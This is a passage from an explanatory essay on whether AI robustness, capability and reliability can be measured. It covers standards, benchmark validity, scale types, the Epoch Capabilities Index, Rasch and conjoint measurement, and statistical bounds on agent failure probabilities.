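| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | A documented domain, dataset and pass mark | Yes, of the tester's choice | None | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A process for finding, measuring and managing risks | Yes, of the organisation's choice | Recommended | Comparison with benchmarks recommended |
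| AI Act, Article 15 | An appropriate level of performance | Required for accuracy, of the provider's choice | None | Commission to encourage common methods |
| EN 18286 | A quality management process | None fixed | None | None |

The missing uncertainty matters even when nothing else is missing. Laboratory A's drop of 7.7 points has a standard uncertainty of about 1 point from sampling alone, so the laboratory can hardly tell whether the drop in the wider population is above or below the 8-point threshold. Under the ISO/IEC draft, testers are to consider the system robust if the measured drop is below the threshold, so the sorter passes.

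NIST has since moved further towards customised testing. Its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until October, describes a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments that suit their own needs. NIST also has a contextual robustness index that combines several kinds of test. The case for customising is strong, since a hospital and a bracket factory don't need the same test, but two organisations can follow the method faithfully and have no result in common to compare. Among other things, NIST asked commenters for help defining "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification".

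### Benchmarks for language models

Most scores for language models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark is more specific than a standard because anyone can see what is in it, but it is often less clear what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviews the construct validity of benchmarks, meaning whether a test captures the attribute its makers had in mind. It covers 445 benchmarks selected from the proceedings of leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the accompanying papers with a common questionnaire about the attribute, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions.

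About 78% of the papers defined the attribute they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered nearly half of the definitions contested. Experts disagree, for example, about what "reasoning" and "harmlessness" cover. Only 16% of the papers used statistical methods to compare models. A metrological uncertainty budget requires much more than a significance test, so the share of benchmarks that include such a budget is probably far smaller.

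The review also shows how a benchmark can measure something besides its stated attribute. A model may solve a logic puzzle but lose the point because it didn't put the answer in the complicated format the benchmark required. The score then depends on both logic and how well the model follows formatting rules. About a quarter of the benchmarks used convenient material such as existing exams. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on one is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers.

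A defender of benchmarks could reasonably treat the score itself as the measurand, defined by the test method as Rockwell hardness is, with no need for a theory of reasoning. But this position only supports claims about the score. A developer who writes "our model reasons better" because it gave two more correct answers is making a claim about reasoning, which is still undefined. Few benchmarks would attract much interest if their makers advertised them only as measures of performance on the questions they contain.

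### The precedent of software metrics

Software engineers faced many of the same problems earlier. In 1976 Thomas McCabe proposed drawing a program as a diagram of steps joined by arrows, and calculating the number of arrows minus the number of steps, plus two. The result, which he called cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through the program. A program with a single either-or choice has four steps and four arrows, so its cyclomatic complexity is 2. The number is exact and reproducible, and many engineers came to treat it as a measure of how complex a program is.

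Norman Fenton argued in *Software Measurement: A Necessary Scientific Basis* (1994) that a count of the paths through a program can't measure its complexity. People often disagree about which of two programs is more complex, because one may have more branches while the other has longer calculations or more tangled data. If programs have no agreed order of complexity, assigning each of them a number only creates the appearance of one. Fenton objected to engineers using the count without first saying what attribute it stood for, not to counting paths itself. He also thought the search for a single general measure of complexity was hopeless.

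In *Software Metrics and Software Metrology* (2010), Alain Abran examined well-known software metrics using the vocabulary of metrology. He asked what attribute each metric concerned, what its unit was and whether its arithmetic made sense. He found serious problems with many of them. McCabe's formula, for instance, subtracts the number of steps in a program's flow chart from the number of arrows connecting them, and it is not obvious what unit the result has.

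The older international series on software quality, ISO/IEC 9126, offered long lists of "metrics". The ISO/IEC 25000 series, which replaced it from 2005, used the word "measure" instead and adopted terms closer to those of metrology. It also introduced "quality measure elements", the basic quantities in a formula, each of which needs a stated property and a method for quantifying it. For example, mean time between failures is operating time divided by the number of failures, and both elements can be specified separately. These changes went in the direction the critics wanted, but it is hard to establish how far the critics caused them.

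The reform was incomplete. Users of the 25000 series still choose which measures to apply and what values are good enough, and better terminology did not produce an agreed order of complexity. ISO/IEC 25059 belongs to this series, so robustness is now part of a framework that has room for proper elements, though nobody has yet agreed on what they should be. Fenton advised giving up on the general attribute and measuring specific ones under their own names. A supplier who followed this advice would replace the claim that the sorter is 92% robust with a report that it gave the correct verdict on 883 of 1,000 photographs from a stated factory with noise of a stated kind and strength, and on 960 without the noise.

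## Which kind of scale each attribute supports

Suppose a rival supplier's sorter gets 941 of the same 1,000 noisy photographs right, against 883 for the first supplier's. The rival can truthfully advertise either 7% more correct verdicts or half as many mistakes (59 against 117). These counts don't establish whether its sorter is 7% more robust or twice as robust, because that depends on which kind of scale robustness supports.

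The representational theory of measurement was developed for questions of this kind. It arose partly from a dispute about measurement in psychology. A 19-member committee of the British Association debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and its members disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, suggested that they should have asked which kind of measurement was involved, and classified scales by how their numbers can be transformed without losing information. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky later developed the mathematics in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971).

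### From comparisons to numbers

The theory starts with objects and an observed relation between them. For example, the objects could be four sorters, A to D, and the relation could be "at least as robust as", which a laboratory establishes by comparing two sorters at a time using a stated method. The two most important axioms are completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that for any two sorters, at least one is at least as robust as the other. Transitivity means that if A is at least as robust as B, and B is at least as robust as C, then A is at least as robust as C.

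If both axioms hold, the laboratory can number the sorters so that a more robust sorter always gets a larger number. One way is to count how many sorters each one is at least as robust as, including itself. If A comes first, B and C tie, and D comes last, the numbers are 4, 3, 3 and 1. But 90, 12, 12 and 5 would also preserve the relation. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) distinguish the problem of whether any numbers can represent a relation from the problem of how unique those numbers are. Here the numbers are far from unique, because any rescaling that keeps the order is permissible.

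A scale that does more than rank requires further observations. Two brackets in one pan of a balance can offset a third in the other, and this physical operation gives meaning to adding grams. Nobody has a comparable operation for robustness. A factory could run two sorters side by side and reject any bracket that either one rejects, but the pair's robustness would depend on whether they fail on the same photographs, so their separate robustness figures would not simply add.

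| Scale | Permissible transformations | Example | A claim that survives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Blood group | These two are the same |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Mohs hardness | This one is harder |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, add a constant | Celsius temperature | This gap is twice that gap |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Mass | This one is twice as heavy |
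| Absolute | None | A count | There are 883 of them |

The scale type depends on the measurement procedure as well as the attribute. The Mohs hardness test records only which minerals scratch which, so it gives an ordinal scale. Indentation methods such as the Vickers test allow a ratio scale of hardness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Robustness might likewise support only an ordinal scale under one test and an interval or ratio scale under another.

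### Which claims are meaningful

A claim about scale values is meaningful only if no permissible transformation changes whether it is true. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* quotes this definition from the mathematician Fred Roberts, who traced it to Suppes's work of 1959 and to Suppes and Zinnes. A claim that is meaningful in this technical sense can still be false. Roberts's example, repeated in *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement*, is the claim to weigh more than the elephant in the zoo, which is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds. The claim that a room is twice as warm as the street is not meaningful, because switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit can make it false.

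This also applies to user ratings. Three people rate two systems for trustworthiness on an ordered scale from 1 to 4. System X gets 3, 3 and 3, and system Y gets 2, 2 and 4, so X has the higher mean, 3 against 2.67. But if the ratings are only ordinal, the distance between categories is undefined, so an analyst could just as well code the top category as 10. The order of the categories and the users' opinions stay the same, but Y now has the higher mean, 4.67 against 3. "X has the higher average rating" is therefore not a meaningful claim about these users' opinions. "X has the higher median" is meaningful, because the medians are 3 and 2 under both codings.

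Some comparisons of means hold under any coding that keeps the order of the ratings. If system Z gets 3, 3 and 4, then its ratings, sorted from lowest to highest, equal or exceed X's in every position, so Z has the higher mean under any such coding. This position-by-position comparison is quick to check, and where it holds, the user of the ratings doesn't need to settle which scale type applies.

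Dividing an ordinal score by another quantity causes a similar problem. Suppes illustrates this in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* with test scores that only rank people. If a 7-year-old scores 3 and a 12-year-old scores 7, the older child has the higher score per year of age, 0.58 to 0.43. Recoding the 3 as a 6 keeps the order of the scores, but the younger child then has the higher score per year, 0.86 to 0.58. A buyer's guide that divided a robustness rating by the system's price would have the same problem.

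Statisticians have long disagreed about how strictly to apply these rules. Stevens thought that most scales in psychology were ordinal and that averaging scores on them was, strictly, improper, but he saw no point in outlawing a practice that often gave useful results. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to software that uses his categories to guide the choice of statistics. Adams, Fagot and Robinson seem to take the most sensible position in *A Theory of Appropriate Statistics*, where they judge a statistic by the statements people make about it. On this view, anyone may compute the mean of 2, 2 and 4, but it is a problem to conclude from it that users trust X more.

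### Pass rates, letter grades and ranks

Pass rates have an absolute scale, as do counts and probabilities, including the failure probability that engineers use for system reliability. Both of the rival's advertisements are therefore meaningful as claims about results on 1,000 photographs. But "twice as robust" assumes that robustness is proportional to the reciprocal of the error rate, and "7% more robust" assumes that it is proportional to the success rate. The test supports neither assumption. If the photographs are a fair test, it supports only the claim that the rival's sorter is more robust.

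Letter grades carry even less information. Suppose a laboratory gives an A for 95% or more, a B for 90% up to 95% and a C for 80% up to 90%. Sorters with 94.9% and 95.1% get different grades, while sorters with 80.1% and 89.9% both get a C. "At least a B" is a sound contract requirement, but an improvement of one grade can mean anything from a fraction of a percentage point to nearly fifteen points. Converting the grades to 4, 3 and 2 to average them raises the same problem as with the ratings.

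A leaderboard rank depends on the competition as well as on the model. If six better models enter, the third-placed model drops to ninth without having changed. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on an online forum, argues that this makes rank a poor measure of progress. A hundred small upgrades advance the top rank a hundred times if a company releases them separately, but only once if it releases them together.

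A leaderboard that publishes only ranks can still depend on assumptions about the distances between scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls a leaderboard ordinal if it uses only which model beats which on each dataset, and cardinal if the sizes of the gaps matter. A leaderboard that averages percentages and then publishes the resulting order is cardinal. Rescaling the scores on one dataset can change its ranks, even though every model keeps its place on that dataset.

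### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory promises something better than order. It is a family of models that estimates a test-taker's level and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the model behind it:

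score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The logistic function σ, an S-shaped curve, turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores.

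Adding the same constant to every C and D changes no predicted score, and neither does multiplying every C and D by some number and dividing every slope by it. These are the permissible transformations of an interval scale, so someone has to choose the zero and the unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. On the public index, Epoch AI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

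On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65. The ratio of GPT-5's capability to GPT-4's depends on where the zero is placed, so it doesn't measure how many times as capable GPT-5 is. The ratio is 1.66 with these values, but the model also allows a zero 10 units lower, which changes the values to 12.65 and 11.60 and the ratio to 1.09. Ratios of differences are the same for any choice of zero and unit. The difference between GPT-4 and o1-mini is 0.56 and the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05, so o1-mini is about halfway between the other two.

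It is less clear whether these differences are real, because they depend on two assumptions. One is that a single number captures a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is not true and that they assumed it for simplicity. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one about identifying places from images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

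The other assumption is the shape of the curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve counts a rise from 27% to 50% and a rise from 88% to 95% as one unit of capability each. If a straight line replaces the curve, the first rise is about three times as large as the second. The two shapes fit the data about equally well. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that flattens at 0% and 100% accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), summarising the dispute among psychometricians, notes that the problem is general, because one can stretch the capability scale in any way that keeps the order and a suitably altered curve will fit the answers equally well.

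Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning that in theory a 10-point gain is equally "impressive" at 100 and at 140. This is true if we assume the logistic curve, but that curve is a convention. According to the forum essay, however, replacing it would change the broad picture very little, since ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with their own ranks.

The choice of scale matters more for claims about the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. They also found that capability tracks the logarithm of the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given rate of success. Under their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6. The same progress is therefore linear on their capability scale but exponential when measured by time horizon, so any claim that AI capability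 is growing steadily or exponentially presupposes a choice of scale.

### Does any trustworthiness attribute have such a scale?

Epoch AI also publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which are areas of capability. A laboratory could in principle apply the same formula to robustness tests. The resulting numbers would have the same freedoms and rest on the same two assumptions, but the single-number assumption looks less plausible for robustness, as the next examples will show.

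*Rating the Raters* (2026), which studies language models as judges of hate speech, may come closest to an interval scale for trustworthiness. The judges answer ten survey questions about each comment by choosing from ordered options such as "agree" and "strongly agree". A many-facet Rasch model then explains the odds of choosing one option over the option just below it by adding separate contributions from the comment, the question and the judge. The judge's contribution is its severity. If the model fits, one can say that the gap in severity between judges P and Q is twice the gap between Q and R. This would help someone choosing a moderation system, but severity is a narrow attribute, since a judge of average severity can still be very inconsistent.

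Most of the other attributes may not even support an ordinal scale. Suppose sorter A gets 90% right in noise and 70% in fog, while sorter B gets 75% in noise and 85% in fog. If "at least as robust as" means doing at least as well under every stress, neither sorter is at least as robust as the other. Completeness fails, so the order is only partial. Any two numbers can be compared, so giving each sorter a single number would impose a ranking or a tie that the results don't support.

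One way out is to call a sorter more robust if it does better under most of the stresses. This can break transitivity. Add a third sorter, C, and a third stress, dim light, and suppose that the sorters rank as follows:

| Stress | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | A | B | C |
| Fog | B | C | A |
| Dim light | C | A | B |

Suppose sorter A beats sorter B in noise and dim light, B beats sorter C in noise and fog, and C beats A in fog and dim light. Each sorter loses to another on two of the three stresses, so none is the most robust and there is no way to number them by robustness. Economists call this a voting paradox, with the stresses as voters. It need not arise in practice. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for structure in real benchmark data that would let evaluators escape such impossibility results, and illustrates one such pattern with scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice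 test. A laboratory would have to check whether robustness tests have a helpful structure.

Cycles can also come from the judge. Many evaluators ask a strong language model which of two answers is better, and rank systems by their wins. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) took models three at a time, some far apart on an existing leaderboard and some close together, and checked whether the judge's preferences on the same instruction formed a cycle. It found cycles in all four kinds of triplet it examined. According to *ELSPR* (2025), an earlier attempt to reduce the problem with six different prompts brought little improvement. An evaluator can still fit chess-style Elo ratings to such data, but the ratings cannot represent a cycle because they place all the systems on a single scale.

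### Perrier's proposal

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to bring this discipline to all AI testing. Under this proposal, anyone who reports a measurement should declare four things: the objects and the relations observed among them, the set of numbers, the rule that assigns numbers to objects, and the transformations of those numbers that leave the information unchanged.

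It would be useful for the bracket sorter's supplier to fill in this form. The supplier might declare the relation "gets at least as many of these 1,000 noisy photographs right", with the count as the rule and no permissible transformations. Or it might declare the relation "at least as robust as". It would then have to say how anyone observes that relation, and would probably have to permit every transformation that keeps the order. It couldn't declare the first relation and then advertise as if it had established the second on a ratio scale.

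Perrier also divides AI systems into five layers, from hardware up to behaviour in society. Energy use, in the bottom layer, has a ratio scale and is already linked to standard units. Higher up, attributes such as alignment have to be inferred from behaviour, as in psychometrics. Perrier lists many of the obstacles to measurement, including partial orders, systems that change during testing, and performance that shifts with context.

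The paper is an extended abstract and doesn't construct a scale for any trustworthiness attribute. Its suggested mathematical test for an "AI observable" also seems too weak to help much. An observable must be a function of the system's state that is measurable in the sense used in probability theory, which mostly requires that one can assign a probability to the function's value falling in a given range. The number of letters in the system's name would pass, and so would an arbitrary robustness score computed by a fixed formula. The requirement to declare relations and transformations is more demanding, because completing the declaration means finding out whether the axioms hold. Perrier assumes that stable attributes exist and treats future success in measuring them as the evidence.

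### Michell's objection

Joel Michell would say that psychologists made the same assumption and then neglected to check it. On Michell's account, measuring means estimating the ratio between two magnitudes of an attribute, so an attribute must have quantitative structure to be measurable. Psychometricians usually write a model in which ability is already a real number, fit it, and report the result. The ECI is open to the same complaint, since C is a real number in the formula before the formula is fitted to any data.

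What would a proper check look like? The usual answer is additive conjoint measurement, which R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced in 1964. It shows how one can find quantitative structure in two attributes by observing only the order of their joint effects, with no physical adding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of temperature and pressure, which jointly determine the volume of a gas. For AI, the two attributes might be the robustness of a sorter and the severity of the noise, and the joint effect the share of verdicts that are correct:

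| Sorter | Strong noise | Moderate noise | Light noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Q | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| R | 72% | 85% | 95% |

R beats Q and Q beats P at every level of noise, but the scores are inconsistent with robustness and noise combining by addition. Reducing the noise from strong to moderate raises P to 62%, above Q's 60% in strong noise, so this reduction is worth at least as much as the gap between P and Q. Reducing it from moderate to light raises Q to 90%, above R's 85% in moderate noise, so this reduction is worth at least as much as the gap between Q and R. If robustness and noise combined by addition, the two reductions together would be worth at least as much as the gap between P and R. P in light noise would then score at least as high as R in strong noise, but P scores 70% and R scores 72%.

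These results violate an axiom called double cancellation. No numbers assigned to the three sorters and the three noise levels can be added to reproduce even the order of the results. Rescaling the percentages wouldn't help, because the argument used only their order. If the table had passed this test and a few others, the laboratory would have had evidence for an interval scale of robustness to noise without having assumed one. Conjoint measurement therefore answers Michell by giving researchers a way to test for quantitative structure.

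The axioms are hard to test in practice because they concern exact orderings, and real results contain sampling error. If each percentage in the example came from a separate set of 1,000 photographs, the 2-point gap that made the example fail the axiom would have a standard uncertainty of about 2 points, so a laboratory could not tell whether the axiom had failed.

### The Rasch reply

The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is probabilistic. The log-odds of a correct answer equal the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. Every question has the same slope, unlike the benchmarks in the ECI. Suppose one system has odds of 4 to 1 on an easy question and another has 2 to 1. On a harder question where the second has even odds, the first must have 2 to 1. The comparison between the two systems therefore doesn't depend on the question, which Rasch called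 specific objectivity. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) explains that the zero is still arbitrary, because only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the answers. But a difference of 0.69 in ability always means double the odds of success.

When data don't fit the model, Rasch's followers change the test, whereas most statisticians would change the model. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which develops a physics test on this basis, treats misfit as a reason to revise the questions, on the grounds that the model defines what measurement requires.

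Benchmark makers may be assuming the Rasch model without realizing it. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that many benchmarks report only the total number of correct answers. If that total contains everything the answers reveal about ability, and the answers are otherwise independent, then the Rasch model must hold and no two questions can be negatively correlated across models. A question that strong models tend to miss and weak ones get right breaks this condition, and may well have a wrong answer key.

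Still, the Rasch reply has two weaknesses. The first is a paradox that Michell pointed out. If test-takers never made chance errors, each would pass every question below their level and fail every question above it, and the results would give only an order. The intervals in a Rasch scale therefore come from the errors, which are an odd source for the structure of an ability. The second weakness is that a test maker can discard every question that doesn't fit the model and get a consistent scale of how systems answer the remaining questions. According to the forum essay, this scale need not be linear in the ability the test was meant to measure. A robustness test that dropped fog because it didn't fit, and kept only noise and blur, would have this defect.

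Some of Rasch's followers argue that the intervals on their scales must be equal because a linear equation can predict the difficulty of questions from their features, as *Thurstone-type Thresholds* does. Such predictions would be impressive evidence that someone understands what makes the questions hard, but they don't establish equal intervals. If the scale were unevenly stretched, a curved equation would predict the same difficulties just as well, though it would be less convenient to use.

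Other psychometricians think Michell asks for too much. According to the textbook chapter *Measurement Theory*, Denny Borsboom and colleagues argue that item response theory already offers useful tools, and Klaas Sijtsma warns that taking Michell seriously would slow psychology down considerably. The chapter adds, reasonably, that slowing down might be worth it.

### When order is enough

One can also accept Michell's point and settle for an ordinal scale. Stevens counted any consistent rule for assigning numbers as measurement, and the metrologists' vocabulary includes ordinal quantities. Order is enough for a factory choosing between two sorters, or for a regulator who requires systems to be at least as robust as a reference system. Mokken models, a type of item response model, drop the assumption about the shape of the curve and are meant only to rank test-takers.

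This permissive view of the word "measurement" seems right, and rejecting it would change little. But an order supports few calculations. A buyer can't weigh a gain in robustness against a price, because the size of the gain is undefined. A laboratory can't attach an ordinary standard uncertainty to an ordinal value either, because a standard deviation is calculated from differences. It can report the probability that it has put two systems in the wrong order, but it needs to test each system more than once to estimate that.

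## Reliability as a failure probability

The case for treating system reliability as a quantity is stronger than for robustness or trustworthiness, because engineers already express reliability as a number. NIST defines reliability only as an ability. Electropedia's *reliability*, an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), also gives a measure of it, the probability that an item performs as required throughout a stated interval under given conditions. A companion entry, Electropedia's *reliability of an item*, allows the interval to be expressed in operating cycles or distance as well as time, provided the unit is clear.

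The earlier requirement for the bracket sorter allows at most five wrong verdicts per 1,000 brackets over an eight-hour shift. The sorter's reliability over one shift is the probability that it meets this requirement, and its failure probability is one minus that. A failure probability of zero means that the sorter never breaks the requirement, and one means that it always does. Both points are fixed, whereas Epoch AI can move the zero of its capability index by convention. A sorter with a failure probability of 1% is therefore half as likely to fail as one with 2%. Calling it "twice as reliable" would be ambiguous, because the two reliabilities are 99% and 98%.

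The failure probability depends on both the sorter and the conditions in which it is used. The sorter may well be deterministic, giving the same result every time for the same photograph, but the brackets, dust and lamps vary from shift to shift. Engineers call the distribution of inputs and conditions in use a system's operational profile. The same sorter can have a different failure probability in another factory, much as the same bracket would have a different weight on the Moon. Weight is still measurable, and so is a failure probability if the tester states the operational profile.

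### How many trials it takes

Suppose the factory checks every verdict during 300 shifts and finds that the sorter broke the requirement in 3 of them. The estimated failure probability is 1%, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, a factor of about 14. If the true probability were at the upper end, 300 shifts would produce 3 or fewer failures only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower end, they would produce 3 or more equally rarely.

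The calculation is simpler if nothing fails. If trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

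After 300 faultless shifts, the factory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 faultless shifts, or 27 years at three shifts a day. One failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 shifts.

The same arithmetic applies to ordinary equipment, and IEC's *Reliability testing* (2023) provides manufacturers with ready-made test plans. Unless otherwise stated, these plans assume independent times to failure and a constant failure rate, and both assumptions are harder to defend for AI systems.

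### Why the average success rate is not enough

Suppose two AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) each complete 90% of an airline's customer requests. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every request. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of the requests and always fails on the other 10%. If the same request comes in eight times, agent A handles it correctly all eight times with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Agent B does so with probability 90%, averaged over requests. Once the airline has identified the requests that B can't handle, it can send them to human staff, but it can't do this with A because A might fail on any request.

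AI researchers write "pass^k" for the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, and "pass@k" for the probability that at least one does. With eight attempts, agent A scores 43% on pass^8 and almost 100% on pass@8, while agent B scores 90% on both. Both metrics are valid probabilities, but pass@8 has little relevance to a customer whose request gets only one attempt.

Estimating pass^k requires repeated runs of the same task. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate gives 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. Estimating pass^8 from five runs requires further assumptions about how the chance of success varies between tasks.

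### The Princeton study of AI agents

The most detailed attempt to measure the reliability of agents is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. It derives twelve metrics from concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power, car safety and process control. The preprint covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs, and the final version covers 15 models.

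The researchers tested agents on 165 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They also used τ-bench, which simulates customer service, but included only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also rephrased the instructions, changed the format of the tools' data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They asked agents how confident they were after each task, and had a language model look for broken rules and judge the harm.

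| Metric | How the study calculates it | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: outcome | How uneven the split between success and failure is over repeated runs | Index |
| Consistency: types of action | Similarity between runs in the mix of actions | Index |
| Consistency: order of actions | Edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's | Index |
| Consistency: resources | Variation between runs in cost, time and so on | Index |
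| Robustness: faults | Success rate when tools fail, divided by the normal rate | Ratio of two success rates, capped at 1 |
| Robustness: environment | The same, with changed data formats and tool interfaces | Ratio of two success rates, capped at 1 |
| Robustness: prompts | The same, with rephrased instructions | Ratio of two success rates, capped at 1 |
| Predictability: confidence calibration | Average gap between stated confidence and success rate | Index |
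| Predictability: discrimination | Chance that a random success has higher stated confidence than a random failure | Probability |
| Predictability: Brier score | Average squared gap between confidence and outcome | Index |
| Safety: compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | Probability |
| Safety: harm | Average weight of the worst violation, where there is one | Index |

Only discrimination and compliance are probabilities as they stand. Discrimination also doesn't depend on the scale of the agent's confidence ratings, because it uses only their order. The indices depend on choices that someone else could reasonably make differently. The harm index, for instance, gives low, medium and high severity the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so a high-severity violation counts as much as four low-severity ones. The resource index is e^(−v), where v is the relative variation. If an agent's resource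 use typically varies by half its mean, this gives 0.61, while the equally natural formula 1/(1 + v) gives 0.67.

Outcome consistency can be converted into the probability that two runs of the same task agree. The index for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. It equals 1 if all runs end the same way and 0 if they split evenly. The probability that two runs agree is p² + (1 − p)², which equals half of one plus the index. An index of 0.5 therefore corresponds to 75% agreement, at least with very many runs. With five runs, an agent that has a 50% chance of success on every task scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can never split evenly. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores between 0.55 and 0.87. Corrected for the small number of runs, these scores mean that two attempts at the same task agree roughly 72% to 92% of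 the time.

The preprint used a different formula for this metric, and four readers found a mistake in it. The formula gave a score of 0 to every task on which the five runs did not all agree, so it accidentally calculated the share of tasks with full agreement instead of the intended index. An agent that succeeds exactly four times out of five on every task would score 0 by the old formula and 0.36 by the new one. *New Paper*, a summary of the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported a range of 30% to 75%. Part of the difference between the two ranges comes from new models and repairs to the test, but anyone who compares the published figures without noticing the change of formula will think that agents have become much more consistent.

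The study's main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents coped well when tools failed, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they were no better at recognising which tasks they would get wrong, and some of the latest were worse. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke rules less often, and wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations.

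Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy. They treat accuracy as how often an agent fails and reliability as how it fails. The weakest agent on the tracker completes only 16.7% of its tasks, yet it scores 0.80 for outcome consistency and 0.69 for reliability overall, partly because it fails so consistently. An engineer using the IEC definition would call it extremely unreliable. By that definition, every rise in the success rate is a rise in reliability per task, so the failure probability could be falling quickly even while the Princeton index improves slowly.

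The benchmarks are also too small to show a very low failure probability. An agent that made no mistakes on the 26 airline tasks could still fail on up to 11% of such tasks, by the exact formula above. For the 165 GAIA tasks, the bound is 1.8%. Rabanser and colleagues think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%. Demonstrating the lower rate would take about 3,000 different tasks without a failure, and the higher rate about 300,000.

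Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the standard definition of reliability and offers the framework as a way to put it into practice. The final paper adds that the definition does not transfer directly to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which tasks agents will meet or under which conditions they will work. It calls the metrics a "working operationalization" and does not claim to have measured reliability in the engineers' sense. It also points out that software engineers counted defects before they had mature theories of reliability.

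That seems right for agents in general, but too pessimistic for particular uses. An airline can list the outcomes that count as failures, draw test requests at random from its own records and keep the model version fixed during the test. It then has a measurand, but only for its own requests.

### Where the probability can go wrong

Changing the definition of failure changes the quantity being measured. Suppose an airline's AI customer-service agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. The agent has succeeded if the airline looks only at the booking, but failed if the airline also looks at whether it followed the rules. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* examined 736 crashes on public roads with automated driving engaged and estimated that only 22% were serious enough to be reportable to the police. Counting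 all the crashes instead of only the police-reportable ones therefore increases the total more than fourfold.

The 3/n bound also assumes that someone notices every failure. When a medical trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. If the factory's inspectors recognise only half of the shifts in which the sorter breaks its requirement, a record with no failures in n shifts supports a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n.

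Dependence between trials is easier to overlook. Suppose all three of the sorter's bad shifts fell on the same day because a lamp burnt out and nobody replaced it until the next morning. If failures tend to last a whole day, the factory has in effect observed 1 bad day in 100. The estimate is still 1%, but the 95% interval widens from 0.2%–2.9% to 0.03%–5.4%. Running ten sorters side by side wouldn't necessarily shorten the 27-year wait either, since ten copies of the same software may all fail on the same unusual bracket.

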